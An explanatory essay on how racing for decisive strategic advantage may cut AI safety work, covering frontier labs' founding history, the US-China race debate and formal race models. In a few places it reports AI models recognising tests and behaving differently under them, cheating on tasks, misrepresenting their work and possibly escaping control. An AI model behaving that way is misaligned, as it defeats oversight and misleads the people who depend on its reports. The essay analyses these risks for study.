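# Racing for decisive strategic advantage as a cause of cuts to AI safety work

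## What the prize is and how it could lead to less safety work

A few companies, most of them in the United States and some in China, are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies and state projects with the most capable systems of their time are called frontier developers. Many people in and around them think that whoever first gets far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else permanently. Some also think that such a system might escape human control. Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at the American company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A developer who wants to be first, or fears that a rival will be, has a reason to skimp on the slow work that makes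 disaster less likely. The claim that developers and governments act on that reason depends on several steps, any of which could be wrong.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). That paper proposes a sharper test, under which the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to rivals at the time, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that a party able to destroy others may still be far from able to dominate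 them.

A decisive strategic advantage is such a demanding standard that the United States arguably fell short of it even in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have taken over the world by bombing Soviet cities during that monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that the ruin of a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Nobody can now settle which of them was right.

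A decisive strategic advantage is even harder to gain over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish an AI-built cyberweapon, which might cripple a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival at the winner's mercy. Only the monopoly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

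The usual argument that software could meet such a high standard is that AI may speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research, and the research yields better systems. Those systems can be put to work right away, whereas better chips take years to arrive. Progress accelerates only if the growing workforce of AI researchers outpaces the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. The paper measures this balance with a number, r. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above 1. The central estimates it cites, based on limited data, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range once AI did all of the research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace would grow tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year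 of today's progress would take about five weeks. If two developers four months apart sped up alike, they would stay four months apart, but at ten times the pace those months would hold more than three years of progress at today's rate, so a small lead might become dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Chan and colleagues are more guarded, noting that scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could each slow the loop. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2014 discussion, agreed that very fast change could give one party a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

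### What safety work is and what it costs

Safety work covers testing, alignment research, security and safeguards. Testers try to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and how it behaves when there are no signs that it is being watched. Alignment researchers try to make the model pursue the goals its developers intend. Security staff work to prevent the model from being stolen and, increasingly, from escaping. Safeguards are filters and monitors that block dangerous requests or detect misbehavior by the model after release.

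Safety work takes time, people and chips that a developer could use to get ahead. Testing a finished model delays its launch, and testing has become harder to do well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so reaching the same degree of assurance probably takes longer than it used to. Most of the people who can analyse a model's behaviour could instead be building its successor. Safety experiments also need the same chips as capability experiments, and these are scarce enough that Chan and colleagues list them among the factors that could slow AI progress.

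Safeguards can also lose a developer customers by blocking legitimate requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, one of its selling points was that its safeguards blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version's, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Developers still largely decide for themselves how much of this work to do. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents that set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts remain voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them legal requirements.

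Suppose a company has finished training its best model. Its testers have found nothing alarming so far, but they suspect the model behaves well because it recognises the tests, so they ask for six more weeks. They guess that the extra work would lower the chance of a serious disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. With no rival in sight, the company would probably wait, because it would lose little besides six weeks of sales. But if a rival were due to release a similar model in two weeks, the company would launch without the extra testing.

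This is corner-cutting, because the company did less safety work than it would have done if no rival were close. A company that would have skipped the six weeks anyway, because it was careless or thought the tests worthless, may be reckless, but competition isn't the reason. The delay in the example is a real sacrifice, because rivals can release many models in that time. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched twelve between them in the six weeks from 7 October to 18 November 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026).

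### From the prize to the cut

Spelled out, the claim that the prize of dominance leads to less safety work has five links:

1. Developers or governments believe that the winner of the race could dominate its rivals.
2. Because they believe it, arriving sooner is worth a great deal to them.
3. Safety work slows them down.
4. They therefore do less of it than they would with no rival close.
5. The chance of disaster that they accept goes up.

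Each of these can fail while the others hold.

Belief in the prize could lead to less safety work even if the prize doesn't exist, provided that people pursue it. Disbelief would prevent this, and it may be more common in governments than talk of a race suggests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction.

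Someone who believes in the prize might still see no reason to hurry. Two of the same researchers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a capable rival could catch up by stealing the winner's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who accepts that should spend on security before speed. Racing openly could also provoke the other side. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that some leaders may take preventive action when faced with a rival's strategic monopoly.

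Safety work generally slows AI development, though not every piece of it does. Rendall and colleagues state that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. But some safety work also improves the product. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. This behavior annoys buyers, so fixing it can pay for itself. AI may also take over part of the safety research; the same paper cites a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

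A hurried developer also doesn't have to save time by cutting safety work. It can spend more money, drop another product or release late. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These releases involved more safety work than the companies had planned to need. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company each agreed that they needed to slow development down. Agreeing doesn't commit them to doing so, but it is hard to explain why they would agree if rivalry always outweighed safety concerns.

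Finally, less safety work does not necessarily mean more danger. The effect depends on what the missing work would have found. If a model can detect the tests and behave differently during them, six more weeks of the same tests might find nothing, and skipping them would only make the launch earlier. A race could also increase the danger even if every company kept its testing schedule, by bringing far more powerful systems years earlier and leaving less time to solve the alignment problem. Counting test-days or safety staff is therefore a poor way to measure risk.

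### Dominance, fear and profit

Even if all five links hold for the company in the example, an outsider could not tell from the launch what motivated it, because at least three motives would lead to the same decision.

The company, or the government behind it, may hope to dominate. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman).

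A competitor may instead race because it fears being dominated. The Hindustan Times reported that American officials worry more powerful AI would give China geopolitical influence and military power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. But a competitor driven only by fear would be content if nobody won, so a rival's verified halt would remove its reason to hurry. A competitor that wanted to dominate would see the same halt as an opportunity.

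Or an AI company may just want the money. Firms rush products to market for much smaller sums than the leading AI companies might earn. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock market flotation, expected the company to take in $53 billion in 2026 and $636 billion in 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. OpenAI recently told its investors that it was aiming for $446 billion in 2030.

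In practice, the desires for profit and power mix, and the people involved may not know how much each one drives them. In September 2026, OpenAI researchers were euphoric over their claim that an internal model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They had started on it after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved it. Some of their motivation was surely pride, and it is hard to tell how much was profit or power. When a company cuts back its tests to beat a competitor to market, this is evidence that rivalry can reduce safety work, but it shows very little about the effect of seeking dominance. Separating the two motives requires comparing cases where one is present and the other is weak.

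### Who is racing at the end of 2026

The front of the race is crowded, and nobody has held the lead for long. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's models overtook it, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers. In November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of one another, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in between. On 26 November Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, and valued both at around $1.2 trillion. Such comparisons can cover only released models, and the companies hold stronger ones back. Open models, which anyone can download, lag by four months, according to an estimate from May that Chan and colleagues cite. In August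 Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese developers, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing were both considering blocking access to their best AI, and described a commercial sprint turning into a national-security standoff. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in what China says or does in public that it is racing for superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

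## How warnings about AI dominance helped start the race

Talk of a race may already have helped start one among AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared the lead in late 2026, were both founded by people who feared what advanced AI would do in the wrong hands. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded their rival xAI. Critics conclude that the people who warned about AI dominance started the race they feared. Part of that claim can now be tested, because a lawsuit has made public much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another.

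### How a warning becomes a reason to build

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the process of machines designing better machines. He wrote that the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The benefit and the danger are hard to separate, because a machine that could take over the world is dangerous for the same reason that it is valuable to whoever controls it. Anyone persuaded of the danger therefore also learns that there is something to gain from controlling such a machine.

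How people respond to a warning about AI dominance depends on their other beliefs. They could stay out, press governments to stop everybody, join the most careful project they can find, or start their own. If they think nobody can stop AI, the first two options look pointless. If they also distrust whoever is ahead, they won't join the leading project, which leaves only trying to build AI first themselves.

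This reasoning ignores the newcomer's effect on everyone else. In an invented example, the present leader has no close rival and runs a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The newcomer is more careful and would run a 10% chance if he were alone. Competition makes both hurry, which raises their risks to 25% and 15%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is still 20%, so the newcomer has to win more than half the time to reduce it. Founders tend to believe they are more careful than their rivals, and the newcomer also has to be right about that.

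### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Few investors then took seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and some who did had learned of it from people who feared it. Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first backers, had given money to the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on how to keep such an AI from destroying humanity. Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through the institute's annual conference. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had been alarmed by Yudkowsky's writing, also invested. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, because he had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The remark is weak evidence by itself,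 since Altman had reason to needle one of his best-known critics.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as Tom's Hardware recounts, which gave the company with the most money in AI the laboratory with the grandest aims. In February 2015 Altman, who was running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Three months later he emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which a nonprofit would own on the world's behalf, and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. In the email, Altman did not explain why he thought AI was unstoppable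 or ask how a second large project might affect the first one's caution.

Musk already distrusted Google. He testified in April 2026, in his suit against OpenAI, that he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the court, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent.

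Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, so a founding story about saving humanity suited his case. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reported that the lawyers fought over how much AI safety had mattered to him. But he had expressed much the same fear in private ten years earlier, in a February 2016 message to Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. There was no lawsuit at the time, so I take the message as fairly good evidence, better than the testimony, that fear of a rival's dominance was among his motives.

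OpenAI at first planned to give its technology away. In a draft announcement from December 2015, Musk wanted AI technology spread "as broadly as possible" so that nobody would hold too much power. A few weeks later, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers objected that openness might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, a researcher Musk had recruited from Google, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its science helped with hiring in the meantime.

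Competition soon made OpenAI more like the companies it had set out to counterbalance. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole staff, and by the next day OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Computing power cost far more. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. That December, Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and just over $90 million from everyone else. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, which Altman defended in court as the only way to raise enough money, according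 to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The same fear had meanwhile turned the founders against one another. During talks about a for-profit company in September 2017, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control. Brockman and Sutskever replied that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Altman also testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). Musk left the board in 2018 and later started xAI. At the trial, he argued that AI had to be kept from anyone trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

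### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders reasoned about OpenAI much as OpenAI's founders had reasoned about Google. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more capable than its predecessors, and researchers alarmed by the pace of progress left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They chose to compete rather than move to universities or campaign for a halt because, they argued, people who want to make the most capable models safe need such models to study.

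That argument doesn't require anyone to believe in a decisive strategic advantage, but Anthropic's leaders came to believe in something close to it. In a fundraising document obtained by the news site TechCrunch in 2023, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. By late 2026 no company had gained such a lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could then liberalise in return for a share of AI's benefits, or face a superior military.

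Current Affairs objects that Amodei describes the terrible power these systems give whoever has them, then works to hand that power to the American military. Amodei answers that democracies can respond to threats from autocracies only by outclassing them militarily. Altman made the same argument in 2015, with Google as the rival instead of China. Each new developer sincerely argued that the previous one was unfit to win, and by entering the race gave the others one more rival to worry about.

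### Whether the companies would have raced anyway

Those who blame the warnings can point to people and money that OpenAI attracted and that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Musk put in $38 million by his own count, The Decoder reports, and Sutskever left Google to join. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that aims to prevent global catastrophes, gave $30 million, according to Transformer. A foundation with that purpose would be unlikely to fund an ordinary software start-up.

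The other side answers that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to work, and that businesses would have competed over it even without the warnings. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues in Toronto built an image-recognition program that beat its competitors by a wide margin. Google hired all three the next year, before Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*. By early 2016 Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, according to a list of salaries that Brockman sent Musk. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000.

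The heads of these companies were not acting on the warnings. According to Musk, Page shrugged them off, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical". Their companies were still spending far more on AI than OpenAI could afford. In 2017, Google researchers also published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and anyone with enough chips could build on it.

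This shows that somebody would have built powerful AI. It is weaker evidence that there would have been a race, because a company far ahead of everybody else has little reason to skip its tests. Karpathy looked at a leading AI conference in January 2018 and found that Google had submitted 83 papers, while the strongest universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. He doubted that any company could catch up without money on Google's scale. OpenAI became the close rival that Google had lacked. Without OpenAI, Facebook or a Chinese company might eventually have become one, but a race that began several years later would have left more time for alignment research.

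It is also hard to know how much credit or blame the warnings deserve, because someone who believes that AI will soon be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to build it, whether or not anyone has warned them. Musk and Altman were ambitious men who liked large projects. If Page had shown concern for human survival, they might have found another reason why Google shouldn't win. The founders' emails to each other can't show what they would have done if they had seen the promise of AI without hearing about the danger.

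There is therefore a strong case that fear of someone else's dominance helped create OpenAI, and a moderate case that it made the race among companies start sooner. A race would very likely have happened without that fear, given how much money later turned out to be at stake.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and Washington

People in government usually feared that China would win. According to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

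At first the talk of a race with China had little to do with AGI. In 2017 China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because some of those involved believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and according to Transformer, the belief then spread through policy circles.

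Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, twenty months after the chip controls. He argued that superintelligence would decide who held economic and military power, that the Chinese Communist Party would come to realise this, and that "the free world's very survival" depended on the outcome. He wanted the United States to build computing and energy capacity on a trillion-dollar scale, and thought a healthy lead would leave room for safety work. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, which mostly invests in energy, chips and data centres. He may have been sincere, but he stood to profit if others acted on his beliefs.

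The essay was widely read in Washington, but it can't have started the policy of holding China back, which was already nearly two years old. It may have encouraged a more extreme proposal. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. The proposal came a few months after the essay and resembles it, which suggests that the essay had some influence but doesn't prove it.

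Under Donald Trump, the race continued even among officials who did not believe AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to market share than to world domination. Companies found talk of a race useful whichever goal it referred to. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". An official or lobbyist who talks of beating China may be trying to gain a decisive strategic advantage, increase exports or block a bill.

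### Whether the race with China is real

Two Cambridge researchers were already worried about talk of an AI race in 2018. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of that talk as well as those of an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They conceded that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They wanted AI researchers to describe their work in ways that would encourage cooperation.

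*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) replied that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself". It argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", made precautions less likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also warned that the perception of a race could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems. If both are right, showing that there is no race would not make the story of one harmless, though it would give people a reason to stop repeating it.

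In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh went further, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly describes the existing AGI race as mostly between American companies.

Transformer's article gives the fullest evidence for this view, but it isn't an independent check, because its author co-wrote the underlying research with ÓhÉigeartaigh. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to. Zhipu, a leading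 Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were running several different AI races, such as one in efficiency. He added that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI.

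Sceptics of ÓhÉigeartaigh's view also have evidence. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips, though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025), argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a geopolitical race for control. Alvin Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but that the idea of a finish line that brings permanent advantage needs much more scrutiny.

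Xi's words fit an ordinary contest over an important industry at least as well as a bid for world domination. Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, but a large one would need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. On the narrow question of whether China was visibly racing to superintelligence, ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument that it wasn't is stronger than his critics' case. But they are right that a great deal of rivalry remains, and it could become such a race.

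He fears that, and calls the story a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during a large AI conference in Shanghai. The plan opened by declaring that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an American researcher at the conference, recalled a Chinese participant saying that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

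## The basic race model: why a larger prize lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) uses a very simple race to model how much safety work a developer will give up to win. Many later models build on it, and its mathematics is short enough to follow in full. The model supports the claim that a larger prize makes developers less safe, but only if the prize is larger relative to what the winner would lose in a disaster. AI could therefore become far more valuable without making the race more dangerous, if that loss grew in proportion.

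### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't change these probabilities, because only the first AI counts.

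Each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team with capability 0 can draw level with a team at the maximum by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them, but if μ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as the slogan "Better dead than Red" does if taken literally.

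The last part of the model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The teams could reach it without calculating it, by each cutting safety a little in response to the others until no team would gain from another cut.

### How far a team cuts

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety. A developer may know its budget and staff exactly and still not know its capability, because it has no idea how hard powerful AI is to build.

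Suppose three teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 start at total safety, and one considers lowering its safety from 1 to 0.99. This would raise its score by 0.01 and its chance of finishing first by about one percentage point. Because the team values its own success 0.5 more than a rival's, the better chance raises its expected payoff by about 0.005. But the team would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.0033. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety. Its rivals have the same incentive, so all three keep cutting.

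The teams eventually stop cutting safety because winning is worth less when it is more likely to end in disaster. Once safety has fallen to two thirds, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has shrunk to 0.0033, which equals the loss from that cut.

In general, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut costs ε/n, the extra risk multiplied by the chance that the team would have won in any case. The gain and the cost are equal when

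s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or 33% in the example. If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, so all the teams choose total safety.

Under this formula, adding teams also raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so loses less by taking extra risk. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would take every precaution, while five would run a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions saves little time, which amounts to raising μ.

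### Where the prize comes in

The prize is hidden inside the enmity. To bring it out, let W be what a team gets from winning safely and L what it gets if a rival wins safely, with a disaster still worth 0 to everyone. The prize is the difference, W − L. Armstrong and colleagues measure everything in units of the team's own success, so L/W is the same thing as 1 − e, and

e = 1 − L/W.

With three teams, μ = 1 and L = 5, if W is 10, the enmity is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 33%, as before. If W rises to 50, the enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 63%. These percentages are calculated from the paper's formula with invented payoffs and are not estimates for real companies.

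If W and L both rise fivefold, to 50 and 25, the prize grows from 5 to 25, but the enmity stays at 0.5 and the risk at 33%. The winner has five times as much to gain by beating its rivals, but it also has five times as much to lose in a disaster, and the two changes cancel out. An AI that cured diseases for everybody, whoever built it, would raise both W and L. A larger prize increases the risk when it grows by a larger factor than L, as it would if the winner could dominate everyone else.

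Lowering L has the same effect as raising W. With W at 50, lowering L from 25 to 5 also raises the risk from 33% to 63%. A government that wants dominance and one that only fears a rival's dominance could therefore cut the same amount of safety work, even though they would respond very differently to an offer to stop racing.

A larger prize raises the risk only up to a limit. With L at 5, the teams cut no safety work until W passes 7.5. At W = 500 the risk is 66%, hardly more than at W = 50, and no prize pushes it above 67%, because the winner still wants to survive to enjoy the prize. Once the prize is that large, its exact size matters less than the number of teams and how much cutting safety helps a team win.

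### Why knowing more makes the teams less careful

The most surprising result in the paper is that the teams are safest when they know least. Suppose now that each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. A weak team knows it can win only by gambling, while a strong one can afford to be careful. In equilibrium a team chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak. When μ is below en − e + 1, the average risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). When μ is larger, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

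If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks only at the team right behind it, which trails by a gap of Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by being less safe by slightly more than Δ, and it would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's possible success is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting its rival to overtake. The leader needs a gap of at least e to take every precaution.

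For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk depends on what information they have. With no information, both choose total safety and the risk is 0%. With private information, each sets its safety at half its capability, which gives an average risk of 33%. With public information, the average risk is 42%, because the capability gap is smaller than 1 in three races out of four, and the leader then chooses less than total safety.

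Public information isn't always the worst case, though. The table applies the paper's formulas to the earlier example of three teams with μ = 1 and L = 5.

| What each team knows | Risk with W = 10 | Risk with W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 63% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 73% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 72% |

With the smaller prize, teams that know only their own capability are the most dangerous. The larger prize increases the danger in every row, but the increase is greatest for teams that know nothing about capability, because the others were already taking large risks.

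Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes keep their progress secret, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model in which hidden capabilities can also make it harder for rivals to keep to a slow pace together.

The public case also gives a reason to trust the direction of the model's results more than its percentages. In the model, if two leaders are exactly level and know it, Δ is 0 and they choose no safety at all, however small the prize. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November 2026, yet both were still testing their AI models. Each may have been unsure what the other was holding back. They also have customers, staff and courts to worry about, which the model leaves out.

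### A race in many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and then finds out who won, but real developers release products along the way, watch one another and change course. Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled that kind of race in *To regulate or not* (2019). Researchers have since turned their model into a game for laboratory experiments, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

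The letters have new meanings in this model. In each round, a developer chooses whether to take precautions, which cost money. A developer that always takes them moves at speed 1 and needs W rounds to reach the prize, B. A developer that never takes them moves faster, at speed s, and finishes in W/s rounds, but it faces a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic version, the setback hurts only the developer that skipped precautions. Both developers also earn some income from their products in each round, and the faster one earns more.

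Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more. Recklessness therefore spreads if it earns more than caution, even if no developer works out the best choice.

Suppose the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers tie and split the prize. Two reckless developers also split it, but they reach it s times as fast, so they earn s times as much per round if they avoid a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s.

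But a reckless developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If each kind of developer races once against a safe opponent and once against a reckless one, the safe developer collects half a prize in total, while the reckless developer collects one and a half prizes, s times as fast. Safety spreads only if the risk cancels this advantage, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If recklessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, developers would all earn more if everyone were safe, but recklessness still becomes the norm. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one reckless developer is enough to take the prize from the other four.

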